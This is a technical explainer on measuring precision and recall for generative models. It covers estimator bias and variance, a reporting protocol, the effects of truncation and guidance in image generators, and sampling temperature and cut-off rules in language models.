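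Taking the minimum has a drawback, which the ImageNet test has already shown. For a perfect model, the complement of precision has an expected value of about 1 − (M/(M + N))^k, so it falls as M grows relative to N. It also falls when the sets are the same size but the model produces one kind of image too often. If a model puts all its samples into one of ten equally common classes, that class has ten generated samples for every real one. At k = 5 the complement is then about 1 − (10/11)^5 = 0.38, even if every image is flawless. Symmetric precision fell in this way in the single-class CIFAR-10 test of Salvy and colleagues, as did precision cover. A low symmetric precision can therefore reflect a lack of variety as well as implausible images.

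### When estimates approach the truth

An estimator is consistent if its result approaches the true value as the number of samples N grows without limit. The ball method with a fixed k is not consistent; in the example on a line, its precision estimate stays at 0.75 when the true value is 1. The neighbour-voting estimator of Sykes and colleagues, with data splitting, is consistent on average if k grows with N, but more slowly.

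As the sample grows, k must become large while remaining a vanishing share of the sample. A small example shows why both conditions are necessary. Suppose 60% of the real images are cats and 40% are dogs, the model generates 40% cats and 60% dogs, and the encoder separates cats from dogs but captures no other difference. The shared mass is 0.8, so precision and recall are both 0.8 at λ = 1. About 60% of any cat's neighbours are real. With k = 5, generated images are still the majority of a cat's neighbours 32% of the time, and the estimate settles at 0.93 however many images there are. With k = 101, this happens only 2% of the time, and the estimate is 0.81. But if k were three-quarters of all the images, for example, a cat's neighbours would have to include dogs.

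The theorem does not give the speed at which the error shrinks. Sykes and colleagues derived a speed for a related estimator, which smooths both sample sets with a ball-shaped kernel of radius σ and computes α(λ) from the two smoothed distributions. Two errors pull σ in opposite directions. Smoothing blurs the distributions, which causes an error of at most a constant times σ. A small σ, on the other hand, leaves few samples in each neighbourhood, which causes a random error of order σ^(−d/2)/√N. Setting the two equal gives σ of order N^(−1/(2+d)), and the expected error is then

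$$\mathbb{E}\,\big|\hat\alpha_\lambda - \alpha_\lambda\big| = O\!\left(\frac{\lambda+1}{N^{1/(2+d)}}\right).$$

The result assumes that the tails of P and Q are no heavier than a Gaussian's and that their densities do not fluctuate too sharply. Some such restriction is necessary because, for sufficiently irregular distributions, no method can guarantee a close estimate of P from samples, however large N is.

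Halving this bound takes 2^(2+d) times as many samples.

| Dimensions | Samples needed to halve the bound | Bound at 50,000 samples relative to 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 16 times as many | 67% |
| 10 | 4,096 times as many | 87% |
| 64 | about 7 × 10¹⁹ times as many | 98% |

Common encoders represent each image with 1,024 to 4,096 numbers. These features usually have far fewer effective dimensions, but the table suggests that even with a few dozen, the usual sample sizes would be far too small to guarantee accurate scores.

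This is an upper bound, and the actual error may be much smaller. Sykes and colleagues are still working on a matching lower bound. They point out that the factor λ + 1 is crude, since no estimate between 0 and 1 can be off by more than 1. No one can compute the smoothed estimator in practice. For the version that classifies held-out items, they bounded the average error but not the scatter around it. None of the theorems covers the ball method in its published form.

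### Random variation and intervals

Any estimate has two kinds of error. Bias is the difference between the true value and the average estimate over many repetitions. Random variation is the scatter of individual estimates around that average. In the Gaussian test at the start of this section, the estimate of precision had a bias of −0.32, and its random variation was probably about 0.005.

Once the real samples and the balls around them are fixed, precision is the average of M independent yes-or-no outcomes, so a precision of p has a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/M). For a precision near 0.7, the 95% interval, which extends about two standard errors to either side, is ±0.028 with 1,000 generated samples, ±0.009 with 10,000 and ±0.004 with 50,000. The interval therefore becomes about seven times narrower between 1,000 and 50,000 samples, while the theoretical bound in 64 dimensions shrinks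 by 6%.

A narrow interval can therefore exclude the true value. With 10,000 samples, the interval for the perfect model in 64 dimensions is about 0.67 to 0.69, although the true value is 1. The interval measures only how much the score would vary between random sets of generated images, which is the relevant variation when ranking two models against the same reference images. For example, VAR-d30 has a precision of 0.82 and JiT-H has 0.78. If each score came from 50,000 generated images, the standard error of the difference is about 0.0025, one sixteenth of the gap. The interval does not include the variation from training the same model again.

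Sykes and colleagues measured the scatter of whole curves. They compared two moderately separated Gaussians in 64 dimensions, repeating each estimate 100 times at several sample sizes. The scatter shrank as the sample size grew, and they judged 10,000 samples enough to compare curves reliably. The voting, kernel, ball and Coverage methods had similar scatter but different biases. In their main tests at this size, agreement with the true curve varied by less than 0.01 between runs, but ranged from 0.13 to 0.97 depending on the method and k. At commonly used sample sizes, bias is therefore a much larger source of error than scatter.

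The simple formula does not work for recall, because each new set of generated images also produces new balls. One large ball can cover hundreds of real images, so the outcomes for the real images are not independent. The most direct way to measure the variation is to generate several sets with different random seeds and compute recall for each. For example, if five sets give 0.61, 0.62, 0.60, 0.62 and 0.61, the mean is 0.612 and the standard deviation is 0.008, which gives a 95% interval of about 0.602 to 0.622 (using the t-distribution for five values). The same procedure works for Coverage, Density and any point on the curve.

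The bootstrap estimates confidence intervals by redrawing samples from the existing set with replacement. Redrawing the images and then recomputing the radii makes the radii too small, because redrawing creates exact copies and a copied image's nearest neighbour is its copy, at distance 0. About 63% of the items in a redrawn set have at least one copy, so at k = 1 most balls would shrink to a point. Redrawing only the yes-or-no outcomes of precision, with the real balls kept fixed, is safe.

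### A protocol

A few habits remove most of the avoidable differences between reported scores.

1. **Use equal sets.** With N = M, the expected Coverage of a perfect model depends only on k, and precision and recall have the same ideal value. If only 5,000 real images are available, it is better to generate several sets of 5,000 than one of 50,000. Extra sets reduce the random variation without changing what the score estimates.
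2. **Fix the reference set.** Every model in a comparison should face the same real images. The images should be a random sample of the reference distribution. A selection by spacing, as in the street-scene study, changes the radii.
3. **State k, N and M with every score.** Scores at k = 1 and k = 5 are not comparable, and neither are scores at 1,000 and 50,000 samples. Anyone who compares a new model with published ones should recompute the old scores under the new settings. If the sets are much larger than usual, k should probably be larger too, as in the square-root rule of Sykes and colleagues.
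4. **Report the score of held-out real data.** Use as many held-out images as generated ones, with no overlap with the reference set.

When a dataset is too small to spare held-out images, one can get the ideal precision from the reference set alone by counting the share of real samples that are among the k nearest neighbours of at least one other real sample. This applies the membership test to each real sample in turn, against the others. Salvy and colleagues use the same leave-one-out idea to scale Clipped Density.

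The score of real data also gives a rough scale for a model's score. If a share x of a model's images are perfect and the rest are far from the data, its expected precision is x times that of held-out real images, so dividing the model's precision by that of the real images gives an estimate of x. Few models' images divide so clearly into these two groups. A model can also score above the real data by concentrating its output where the balls overlap most, which probably explains why VAR-d30 had a precision of 0.82 while real ImageNet validation images had 0.75.

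## Truncation and guidance in image models

Truncation in GANs and guidance in diffusion models are the two most common settings that a user can change after training. Both trade variety for quality, so the same trained model can have different precision and recall scores depending on the setting.

### How truncation works

StyleGAN makes a face in three steps. It draws a random vector z, one network turns z into another vector w, and a second network turns w into a picture. Vectors far from the average w̄ are rare in training, which is probably why they tend to give the broken faces. Truncation pulls each vector towards the average before the last step:

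$$w' = \bar w + \psi\,(w - \bar w).$$

StyleGAN's truncation moves each latent vector w toward the average w, keeping a fraction ψ of its original distance. At ψ = 1 nothing changes, at ψ = 0.5 every vector moves halfway to the average, and at ψ = 0 a model trained on faces draws the same average face every time. Truncation doesn't change the network's weights, so users can apply it to any trained model. BigGAN instead truncates the input noise z by keeping each coordinate within a fixed range.

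### The StyleGAN and BigGAN sweeps

Kynkäänniemi and colleagues used nearest-neighbour balls to compute precision and recall for one StyleGAN trained on faces at many levels of truncation. Under full truncation, precision was high and recall was zero. As they reduced truncation, precision fell and recall rose. They interpreted the final recall as roughly the share of the training set that the generator can reproduce. This interpretation is too pessimistic, because even a perfect model can score well below 1 on this estimator.

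The recall of zero at ψ = 0 is correct, but the estimator would also give zero for any set with enough exact copies of each image. At ψ = 0 all generated points coincide, so every ball has radius 0 and no real image can fall inside one. Vashist and colleagues produced the same result by using 50,000 real ImageNet images as the "generated" set and replacing more and more of them with copies of the rest. Recall was 0.71 with no copies and 0.49 with 20,000 distinct images. With 10,000 distinct images, each present five times, it was 0 because at k = 3 each image's third-nearest neighbour was a copy of itself, even though the images still covered all 1,000 classes.

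The clustering estimator gave different results for the same StyleGAN. Precision and recall both rose as truncation was removed, and both ended up implausibly high. The likely cause is that crowded generated images form clusters with no real ones, which is the explanation Kynkäänniemi and colleagues gave for the heavily truncated set-up described earlier.

Suppose truncation is so strong that one cluster holds every generated image and 2% of the real ones. The estimated curve reaches precision 1 only at recalls up to 0.02, and F₁/₈ is 0.57. If the cluster is tighter and holds 0.1% of the real images, F₁/₈ is 0.06, and if it holds none, F₁/₈ is 0. Easing truncation spreads the generated images over clusters with more real ones, so both scores rise.

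Part of the low precision comes from the definition of F₁/₈. Clustering adds a further error, because it can put a dense group of good generated faces in a cluster of their own even when real faces surround them.

For BigGAN, the researchers swept ψ from 0.3 to 1.0 on separate ImageNet classes and found differences that a single curve for the whole dataset would hide. Precision was high throughout for classes that are mostly texture, such as lemons, and clearly lower for classes that need an exact overall structure. Dogs and cats had precision similar to the texture classes but recall similar to the structured ones. ImageNet has almost a hundred dog breeds, so the model had far more dog pictures to learn from, which probably improved the dogs it generated.

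### Which kind of truncation is best

Kynkäänniemi and colleagues also compared seven ways of truncating StyleGAN, each at several strengths.

| Method | What it does | Precision against recall |
|---|---|---|
| Reject by distance | discards w if it is too far from the average | worse than rejecting by density |
| Reject by density | fits a Gaussian to w and discards improbable vectors | better than rejecting by distance |
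| Clamp | moves improbable vectors to the edge of the probable region | considerably better than rejection |
| Interpolate | pulls every w towards the average | close to clamping |
| Interpolate z | does the same to z | clearly inferior |
| Cut off z | limits each coordinate of z | clearly inferior |
| Random replacement | replaces a random share of the w vectors with the average | precision rises, and so does recall, slightly |

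The last row is suspicious because replacing many of a model's faces with one average face should not make the model more varied. Suppose the generated faces have a precision of 0.70, and we replace a random 80% of them with an average face that lies inside the balls around real faces. Precision rises to 0.2 × 0.70 + 0.8 × 1 = 0.94, although the model is no better at generating faces.

The 10,000 remaining faces can still be anything the model could generate before, so the support and the true support recall are unchanged. Estimated recall rises only because the varied samples are now sparser. The ball from one of them to its third-nearest neighbour contains about five times as much of the original distribution as before, so it can include real images that the smaller balls missed.

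Vashist and colleagues found a similar effect in real images. In a set of 50,000 images covering all 1,000 ImageNet classes, they raised the share belonging to 100 of the classes from 10% to 90%. Recall rose from 0.711 to 0.740, while FID worsened from 0.76 to 26.64.

When Kynkäänniemi and colleagues plotted precision against FID instead of recall, interpolation and random replacement looked much worse and clamping was clearly best. They reached the same conclusion by inspecting the images. Interpolation is the formula given above, so some of the good precision and recall from the usual way of truncating StyleGAN is also due to crowding.

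### How guidance works

A diffusion model starts from pure noise. At each step a network predicts the clean image from the noisy one, and the sampler moves part of the way towards that prediction. With classifier-free guidance, the network makes two predictions at each step, D₁ with the class label or text prompt and D₀ without it. The sampler then moves towards

$$D_w = D_0 + w\,(D_1 - D_0).$$

At w = 1 this is the ordinary prediction with the prompt. A larger w moves the result past that prediction, further from the one without the prompt. For example, if a pixel's predicted brightness is 0.40 without the prompt and 0.50 with it, w = 4.5 gives 0.85. In *autoguidance*, a related method, D₀ comes from a smaller or less trained version of the model instead. As with truncation, no retraining is needed.

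Guidance differs from sampling from a sharper version of the conditional distribution, although it is often described that way. *Information-Theoretic Classifier-Free Guidance with Adaptive Schedule Optimization* (Chen, Xu and Bu, 2026) shows the difference on two overlapping Gaussians, for which every prediction can be computed exactly. Increasing w pushed the two classes of samples farther apart and concentrated each class more than sharpening the distribution would. At w = 5 each class was too narrow, and some samples had moved to places where the original data are improbable. Strong guidance can therefore reduce precision as well as recall.

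*Guidance as Variance Matching* (Backour, Lukoianov and colleagues, 2026) attributes the loss of variety to the similar errors a trained network makes on similar noisy images. Guidance magnifies the difference between the two predictions, including these shared errors, and so pushes neighbouring samples towards the same outcome. In a simulation with ten Gaussians, shared errors concentrated the samples on fewer clusters while keeping them on the true ones, much as guidance did with trained networks. The explanation is plausible, but it leaves out what the prompt itself contributes.

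### A sweep on Stable Diffusion 3.5

The same paper includes a detailed sweep for the text-to-image model Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, using 10,000 images per setting, captions from the COCO photo collection and k = 3. It gives numerical values for precision at more settings than for recall.

| w | Precision, Inception | Recall, Inception | Precision, DINOv2 | Recall, DINOv2 | FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
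| 1 (no guidance) | 0.464 | 0.612 | 0.542 | 0.524 | 21.20 |
| 1.6 | 0.623 | – | 0.665 | – | 13.40 |
| 2.4 | 0.678 | – | 0.722 | – | 15.60 |
| 3.5 | 0.694 | – | 0.740 | – | 18.88 |
| 4.14 | 0.684 | 0.454 | 0.748 | 0.570 | 20.15 |
| 4.5 (published default) | 0.685 | 0.461 | 0.744 | 0.555 | 20.58 |
| 11.5 | 0.614 | – | 0.722 | – | 23.26 |

With Inception features, going from no guidance to the default raises precision by 0.22 and lowers recall by 0.15, the expected trade-off. With DINOv2 features, both scores rise. Backour and colleagues report that recall worsens as w rises beyond 2, so DINOv2 recall must have climbed before that and then partly fallen back. Recall may climb at first because the unguided images are so poor that few real photographs lie near any of them.

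Precision also stops rising, peaking at a guidance scale of about 3.5 with Inception features and 4.1 with DINOv2 features. With Inception, precision is lower at a scale of 11.5 than at 1.6.

Some kinds of extra variety improve neither precision nor recall. With guidance off, adding random noise to each prediction lowered Inception precision from 0.464 to 0.401 and recall from 0.612 to 0.541.

The trade-off between precision and recall is cleaner on ImageNet. For EDM2-XXL, a large class-conditional model, raising the guidance weight w from 1.20 to 5.73 increased DINOv2 precision from 0.799 to 0.875 and cut recall from 0.784 to 0.485. Inception features showed the same pattern. Under autoguidance, raising w from 2.05 to 9.45 lowered DINOv2 precision from 0.807 to 0.684 and recall from 0.836 to 0.771. With Inception features, precision dropped from 0.751 to 0.432 while recall rose slightly.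 Scattered bad images might explain that rise, because the large nearest-neighbor balls around them can cover more real images.

The effect of guidance on precision and recall also depends on the reference set. Sykes and colleagues generated landscapes at various guidance scales and compared them with a reference set generated from the same prompt at a scale of 5. Precision and recall both peaked at 5 and fell on either side. Images generated below 5 were worse than the reference images and had more varied scenery, while those generated above 5 probably followed the prompt too closely.

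The best guidance scale w depends on the purpose. On Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, it was 1 for Inception recall, 1.6 for FID and 11.5 for a score of how well the image matches its caption. In a blind comparison with 41 raters, people preferred images at w = 4.14 to those at 1.6, but they judged two pictures at a time, so they could not have noticed a loss of variety across the whole set.

### Comparing models along their sweeps

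In a table with one row per model, the scores depend on both the model's quality and the chosen setting. A small change in guidance within one model could produce a gap like the one between VAR-d30 and JiT-H, which have the same FID but differ by 0.04 in both precision and recall. Vashist and colleagues ran about thirty image generators at the default settings that each model's makers released. This reflects how people use the models, but it tests each model at only one of its possible settings.

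Choosing each model's setting by its lowest FID does not remove the problem, because the best setting moves around.

- For a generator in *Acceleration of Diffusion Language Model through Discrete Average Generator* (2026), the best w on ImageNet was 3.0 with four sampling steps and 1.5 with eight. At both step counts, precision rose and recall fell steadily as w increased from 1.5 to 5.
- *Equivalent Flows, Unequal Learning* (2026) tested scales from 1.0 to 3.0 on several sizes of one model. The lowest FID was at 2.3 for the large version and at 3.0 for the base version. Since 3.0 was the end of the range, the base version's true optimum may be higher.
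- *Co-Evolving Paths and Flows via Path-Flow Alignment* (2026) chose the scale separately for each model and found that its training method had higher recall and lower precision than the baseline. A lower guidance scale could have the same effect, so the paper's additional tables of both scores across the sweep are the better evidence.

It is better to run every model at several settings, with the same sampler, feature space, k and sample sizes, and plot precision against recall. A model whose curve lies above another's throughout is better at every trade-off. If the curves cross, the better choice depends on how much quality or variety the user needs. *Not All Prediction Targets Keep Training-Free Diffusion Guidance on the Manifold* compares guidance methods with curves of this kind. Each point on these curves comes from a different distribution, whereas the precision-recall curve of Sajjadi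 and colleagues describes a single learned distribution.

If a table has room for only one number per model, it should compare the models on one score at equal values of the other. Suppose model A has precision 0.78 and recall 0.63, while model B has 0.82 and 0.59 at its default guidance and 0.76 and 0.65 with weaker guidance. A straight line between B's two points gives a recall of 0.63 at precision 0.78, the same as A's.

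Chen and colleagues' results show when a sweep is necessary. They compared constant guidance, interval guidance, which applies guidance only at intermediate noise levels, and their own optimized schedule. They ran each method at its lowest-FID setting and scored it using DINOv2 features.

| Model | Guidance | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| EDM2-S | constant, w = 1.4 | 0.782 | 0.717 |
| EDM2-S | interval, w = 2.1 | 0.795 | 0.747 |
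| DiT-XL/2 | constant, w = 1.5 | 0.799 | 0.704 |
| DiT-XL/2 | optimized schedule | 0.828 | 0.691 |

On EDM2-S, interval guidance has better precision and recall. On DiT-XL/2, the optimized schedule has higher precision but lower recall, a result that slightly stronger constant guidance might also have achieved. Chen and colleagues plot the full curves and note that the methods differ less clearly in precision and recall than in FID and classification accuracy.

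*Initialization is Half the Battle* (2026) compares Stable Diffusion 1.4 with and without a method that changes the starting noise, at guidance scales from 3.5 to 7.5. Recall fell as guidance increased, and the method gave more diversity at every scale. If a method also lowers precision at every scale, it might do no more than weaker guidance would, so the comparison needs to be made at equal precision rather than at equal guidance scale.

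Other sampling controls used alongside guidance can also change precision and recall. In *Flow Matching with Uncertainty Quantification and Guidance* (2026), increasing a second guidance term at a fixed classifier-free scale lowered recall, while precision rose or peaked at an intermediate strength. A reported score should therefore come with the value of every such setting, the number of sampling steps, and whether guidance is constant or varies between steps. Readers also need the guidance formula, because some papers use w = 0 rather than w = 1 to mean no guidance, and for autoguidance they need to know which weaker model supplied D₀.

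## Language models and sampling temperature

Users of a language model can change its sampling temperature without retraining it, much as users of an image generator can change truncation. A language model's probabilities are known exactly, but the distribution of good texts is not, so evaluators either compare samples or choose tasks whose answers they can check.

### Neighbourhoods of texts

Le Bronnec, Verine and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring Precision and Recall to assess the quality and diversity of LLMs*, applied the nearest-neighbour balls of Kynkäänniemi and colleagues to text. Their procedure has four steps:

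1. Draw 4,000 texts from the reference set and generate 4,000 with the model.
2. Pass each text through GPT-2 Large, an older language model, and use the output of its last layer as the feature vector. Scores from five other networks correlated positively with these.
3. Pool the two sets and apply principal component analysis, which keeps the directions in which the vectors vary most. Here it keeps enough of them for 90% of the variance.
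4. Draw a ball around each text that reaches to its fourth-nearest neighbour in the same set, then compute precision and recall as for images.

The third step pools the two sets, so each model gets a slightly different feature space. The sample is much smaller than the usual 50,000 for images because generating text is slow. Scoring 4,000 texts took under five seconds on a laptop, but generating them with a 70-billion-parameter model took about 40 hours on four graphics cards.

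In the main test, each model continued web articles from their first ten words. Chat models, which developers fine-tune to follow instructions, had higher precision and lower recall than the pretrained models they came from. Larger models had higher recall. MAUVE, a single-number measure of the difference between two sets of texts, did not distinguish chat models from pretrained ones.

Le Bronnec and colleagues sampled each chat model and its base model at the same settings, so comparing the two is sound. Comparisons between families are less sound because the temperatures differed. The paper used the developers' defaults of 0.6 for Llama 2 and 0.7 for Mistral, and 1.0 for Pythia, for which it found no recommended value. Temperature alone could account for some of the difference between these families.

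Precision also varies with the choice of reference texts, because it depends on the balls around them. Drawing new reference texts gave precision a standard deviation of 0.024, while generating a new set of texts gave standard deviations of only 0.005 for precision and 0.011 for recall. The paper therefore recommends using the same references for every model.

In another test, models wrote Wikipedia-style biographies from prompts with varying numbers of examples. With one example, Mistral 7B Instruct kept writing about the same people. Of the four biographies printed in the paper, one is of Albert Einstein and three are of Marie Curie. Recall was low, and so was precision, because scientists make up only a small part of the reference set. More examples raised precision for all models and restored much of the chat models' recall, until both scores levelled off.

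The method can also compare two models when no reference texts exist, by using one model's texts as the reference. With creative writing by Llama 2 70B Chat as the reference, Mistral 7B Instruct had a precision of 0.99 and a recall of 0.83. Swapping the models' roles nearly swapped the scores, to 0.82 and 0.98, as the definitions predict. These scores suggest that Mistral's texts occupy a smaller region inside the one Llama's texts occupy.

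Newer studies confirm the loss of variety, though with scores that do not use a reference distribution. Klypa and Cherednichenko (2026), in *Diversity in Large Language Models under Supervised Fine-Tuning*, fine-tuned six models of 8 to 14 billion parameters on a standard set of instructions. They measured Self-BLEU, the overlap in wording between a model's answers to the same prompt, so lower values mean more variety. On short writing tasks, fine-tuning raised Mistral-12B's Self-BLEU from 12.7 to 44.5 and its quality score from a language-model judge from 3.8 to 4.2 out of 5.

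*Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) tracked three versions of one base model through the stages of their training, using a diversity score computed from sentence embeddings. In the "Think" version, fine-tuning on example answers removed 45–80% of the base model's diversity, depending on the task, and later training on preferences between answers removed little more. In the "Instruct" version, fine-tuning on example answers removed 8–73% and preference training another 2–63%. The "RL-Zero" version kept 71–105% of the base model's diversity. The loss therefore depends heavily on the training recipe, so attributing it to "chat fine-tuning" in general is too broad.

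### Proxies for checkable answers

For code and mathematics, a program can check each answer, so no embedding is needed. The usual measure is pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts at a problem is correct, averaged over problems. Verine and colleagues use pass@1 for precision, since it is the share of the model's output that is correct. For recall they use pass@100 − pass@1, the gain from 100 attempts instead of one.

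To estimate pass@k for a problem, one generates n answers, with n at least k, and counts the c correct ones. The estimate is the probability that a random choice of k of these answers includes a correct one:

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \binom{n-c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}.$$

With ten answers, two of them correct, pass@5 is 1 − 56/252 = 0.78.

Pass@1 is a natural measure of precision, but pass@100 − pass@1 is a flawed proxy for recall because it can rise when a model only becomes less reliable. If model A solves every problem with probability 0.5 on each attempt and model B does so with probability 0.05, both solve nearly everything in a hundred attempts. The recall proxy is 0.50 for A and 0.94 for B, so the weaker model has the higher "recall". A model that never fails would score 0. It is therefore worth adding the two proxies to recover pass@100.

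Even pass@100 counts solved problems, not distinct solutions, so a model that writes the same correct program every time scores as well as one that produces ten different correct programs. *Not All Layers Need Tuning* (2026) uses metrics closer to the original definitions of precision and recall, based on questions with a known list of valid answers. Precision is the share of the model's answers that match something on the list, and "coverage-n" is the share of the list that appears in the model's answers. As in support recall, one appearance is enough, but coverage-n depends on the number of answers generated.

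### One token at several temperatures

At each position, a language model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, called a logit, and a softmax turns the logits into probabilities. Temperature t divides the logits before the softmax. In terms of the probabilities Q(x) at t = 1, the new ones are

$$Q^t(x) = \frac{Q(x)^{1/t}}{\sum_y Q(y)^{1/t}}.$$

As t approaches 0, the model always picks its most likely token, and as t grows, all tokens approach the same probability.

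A softmax never gives a token a probability of exactly zero, so the model can produce every text at any temperature above zero, and its support recall is always 1. Nearest-neighbour estimates of recall still change with temperature, because they are computed from only a few thousand samples and depend on how spread out those samples are. At a low temperature the samples lie close together, so the balls around them are small and many reference texts fall outside.

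A single-token example shows both effects. Suppose P is uniform over 10 acceptable tokens in a vocabulary of 1,000. The model gives five of them a probability of 0.18 each and the other five 0.01 each. It spreads the remaining 0.05 evenly over the 990 unacceptable tokens.

At t = 2, each probability is replaced by its square root, which is 0.424 for a common token, 0.1 for a rare one and 0.0071 for an unacceptable one. Multiplying by the number of tokens of each kind gives 2.12, 0.50 and 7.04, which add up to 9.66. Dividing by this total gives the three groups probabilities of 0.22, 0.05 and 0.73. Support precision is the sum of the first two, 0.27.

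For recall, take the point λ = 0.5 on the precision-recall curve, where

$$\beta = \sum_x \min\left(P(x), \frac{Q^t(x)}{0.5}\right).$$

Each acceptable token adds twice its probability to recall, up to a limit of 0.1. At t = 2, a common token has probability 0.0439 and adds 0.088, while a rare one has probability 0.0104 and adds 0.021. There are five of each, so recall is 0.54. At t = 1, each common token adds the full 0.1 and each rare one adds 0.02, so recall is 0.5 + 0.1 = 0.60.

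| t | Each common token | Each rare token | All unacceptable tokens | Support precision | Recall at λ = 0.5 | Expected coverage-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.199 | 0.0006 | 0.00002 | 1.00 | 0.51 | 0.53 |
| 1 | 0.180 | 0.0100 | 0.050 | 0.95 | 0.60 | 0.82 |
| 1.2 | 0.153 | 0.0138 | 0.166 | 0.83 | 0.64 | 0.87 |
| 1.4 | 0.118 | 0.0149 | 0.338 | 0.66 | 0.65 | 0.89 |
| 2 | 0.044 | 0.0104 | 0.729 | 0.27 | 0.54 | 0.82 |

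The last column is the expected share of the ten acceptable tokens that appear in 100 draws. It changes with temperature in the same way as recall at λ = 0.5, while support recall is 1 at every temperature.

Raising the temperature from 1 to 1.4 moves 0.31 of the probability away from the common tokens, with only 0.02 going to the rare acceptable tokens and 0.29 to the unacceptable ones. Each unacceptable token is very unlikely, but together they gain this much because there are 990 of them. Lowering the temperature avoids this problem because it reduces the probability of the unacceptable tokens fastest, but it also makes the rare acceptable tokens almost vanish.

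Errors accumulate over the tokens of a text. If a text consists of 20 independent tokens like this one and is acceptable only when every token is, precision falls from 0.95 to 0.95²⁰ = 0.36 at t = 1 and from 0.83 to 0.03 at t = 1.2.

### The theorem on sparse targets

Verine and colleagues prove a general limit of this kind. They call a distribution over texts sparse if it gives nonzero probability to only a tiny share of all possible token sequences. Let V be the vocabulary size, L the text length, and Z the largest difference between two logits at any position.

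The proof starts with one token. Compared with the most likely token, every other token has a weight of at least e^(−Z/t) in the softmax. The V weights therefore add up to at least V·e^(−Z/t), and no token can have a probability above e^(Z/t)/V. A text of L tokens can have at most this probability raised to the power L. Precision sums over the texts that P allows, and none of them can contribute more than that, so

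$$\alpha_\lambda \le \frac{|\operatorname{supp} P|}{V^L}\, e^{ZL/t}, \qquad \beta_\lambda \le \frac{1}{\lambda}\,\frac{|\operatorname{supp} P|}{V^L}\, e^{ZL/t}.$$

The fraction is the sparsity of P. A higher temperature shrinks the exponential factor, and with it the best possible precision and recall.

The bound is loose at ordinary temperatures. In the example, Z is ln(0.18/0.0000505) = 8.18 and the sparsity is 0.01. At t = 2, the bound on precision is 0.60, while the true value is 0.27. At t = 1, the bound is 36, which is no restriction because precision cannot exceed 1. The bound drops below 1 only when t exceeds 1.78. The theorem shows that very high temperatures make both scores poor, but it cannot be used to explain how they change just above t = 1.

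For that, Verine and colleagues analyse an artificial model that matches P except at two positions. At one it gives some acceptable tokens too little probability, and at the other it gives a share ε to unacceptable tokens. With K acceptable tokens per position, the highest precision at temperature t is

$$\alpha_\infty = \frac{(1-\varepsilon)^{1/t}}{(1-\varepsilon)^{1/t} + (V/K-1)^{1-1/t}\,\varepsilon^{1/t}},$$

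which falls steadily from 1 towards K/V as t rises. Recall typically rises at first and then falls. It ends up below its value at t = 1 if the neglected acceptable tokens together already had a probability of more than K/V. Since K/V is usually tiny, most reasonable models meet this condition.

The argument depends on real text being sparse. To check this, the researchers measured how much of the vocabulary held most of the probability in a strong model's predictions at the least restricted position in each text. For competitive programming, 0.03% of the vocabulary held 90% of the probability, and 8% held 99%. For stories, the figures were 4% and 25%. The choice of token is thus much freer in stories than in code, at least at these positions, so the argument is stronger for code.

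### Temperature sweeps on real tasks

Verine and colleagues ran experiments on four tasks.

**Integer multiplication.** A very small model learned to write two two-digit numbers and their product modulo 97. The reference distribution is uniform over the pairs of numbers, so the researchers could compute precision and recall directly. They made some first digits too rare in the training data, reproducing the fault in the artificial case. As temperature rose, recall increased to a peak and eventually fell to zero.

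Llama 3.1 models with 8 and 70 billion parameters were sampled at temperatures from 0.2 to 2 on 165 difficult programming problems from CodeContests. Lower temperatures raised pass@1, the probability of solving a problem in one attempt, and reduced the gain from further attempts. However, temperature did not affect pass@1 for an 8-billion-parameter version trained further by reinforcement learning with rewards based on its code. Raising the temperature above the usual settings improved the recall proxy little or not at all before reducing it.

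**WritingPrompts.** For stories written from short prompts, the researchers used the neighbourhood method with 2,000 texts. Precision again rose as the temperature fell, and recall again hardly improved at higher temperatures. Recall was very low throughout. Olmo-1B, a small model fine-tuned on these stories, had a precision of 0.814 and a recall of 0.089 at t = 1. Its support recall is 1, so the low recall reflects how thinly 2,000 generated stories cover the human ones, not what the model could write.

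MathQA-Python consists of simple mathematics problems to solve with short programs. Raising the temperature from t = 1 to t = 1.6 lowered the fine-tuned Olmo-1B's pass@100, the share of problems solved within a hundred attempts, from 0.79 to 0.67. The recall proxy, pass@100 minus pass@1, rose from 0.37 to 0.47 only because pass@1 fell more, from 0.42 to 0.20. For an instruction-tuned Llama model, raising t from 0.5 to 1 increased pass@100 from 0.48 to 0.56. The scores come from separate tables that disagree about another model at the same settings, so the exact sizes of these changes are uncertain.

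Together, the tasks support the claim that lowering the temperature increases precision and reduces recall, while raising it far enough reduces both. In between, raising the temperature can still increase recall, up to a point that varies with the model and the task. A paper that reports one temperature per model cannot show whether a model has reached that point.

### Cutting off the tail

Most of the precision lost at high temperature comes from the long tail of unlikely tokens, which three common rules remove. Top-k keeps the k most likely tokens, top-p keeps the smallest group of tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p, and min-p keeps tokens whose probability is at least a set fraction of the most likely token's. Unlike temperature, these rules shrink the support, so they can lower support recall.

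In the token example, a top-k cut-off at 10 keeps exactly the acceptable tokens. Precision is then 1 at every temperature, and raising t from 1 to 2 increases recall (at λ = 0.5) to 0.88. A top-p cut-off at 0.9 keeps only the five common tokens, and support recall drops to 0.5. Truncation keeps exactly the acceptable tokens only if they rank above the rest and the cut-off falls right after the last of them.

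Verine and colleagues tried top-p sampling on WritingPrompts at t = 1, along with "KL-guided" sampling, which varies the temperature from token to token.

| Sampling rule | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| no cut-off | 0.848 | 0.086 |
| top-p, p = 0.9 | 0.805 | 0.058 |
| top-p, p = 0.8 | 0.886 | 0.033 |
| top-p, p = 0.5 | 0.996 | 0.001 |
| KL-guided, strongest setting | 0.757 | 0.061 |

They conclude that top-p raises precision at the expense of recall. This holds for p ≤ 0.8, but at p = 0.9, a common choice, both scores fell. The drop in precision is more than three times the standard error expected from 2,000 texts, so random variation in the generated sample probably doesn't explain it.

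*Sampling More, Getting Less* (Banayeeanzade, Yang and colleagues, 2026) studied 14 newer models to find out why such cut-off rules disappoint. It defines precision and recall for the cut-off. At one position, precision is the share of kept tokens that are valid, and recall is the share of valid continuations that remain reachable. For whole texts, precision is the probability that sampling uniformly from the kept tokens produces a valid text, and recall is the share of valid texts that the model can still generate.

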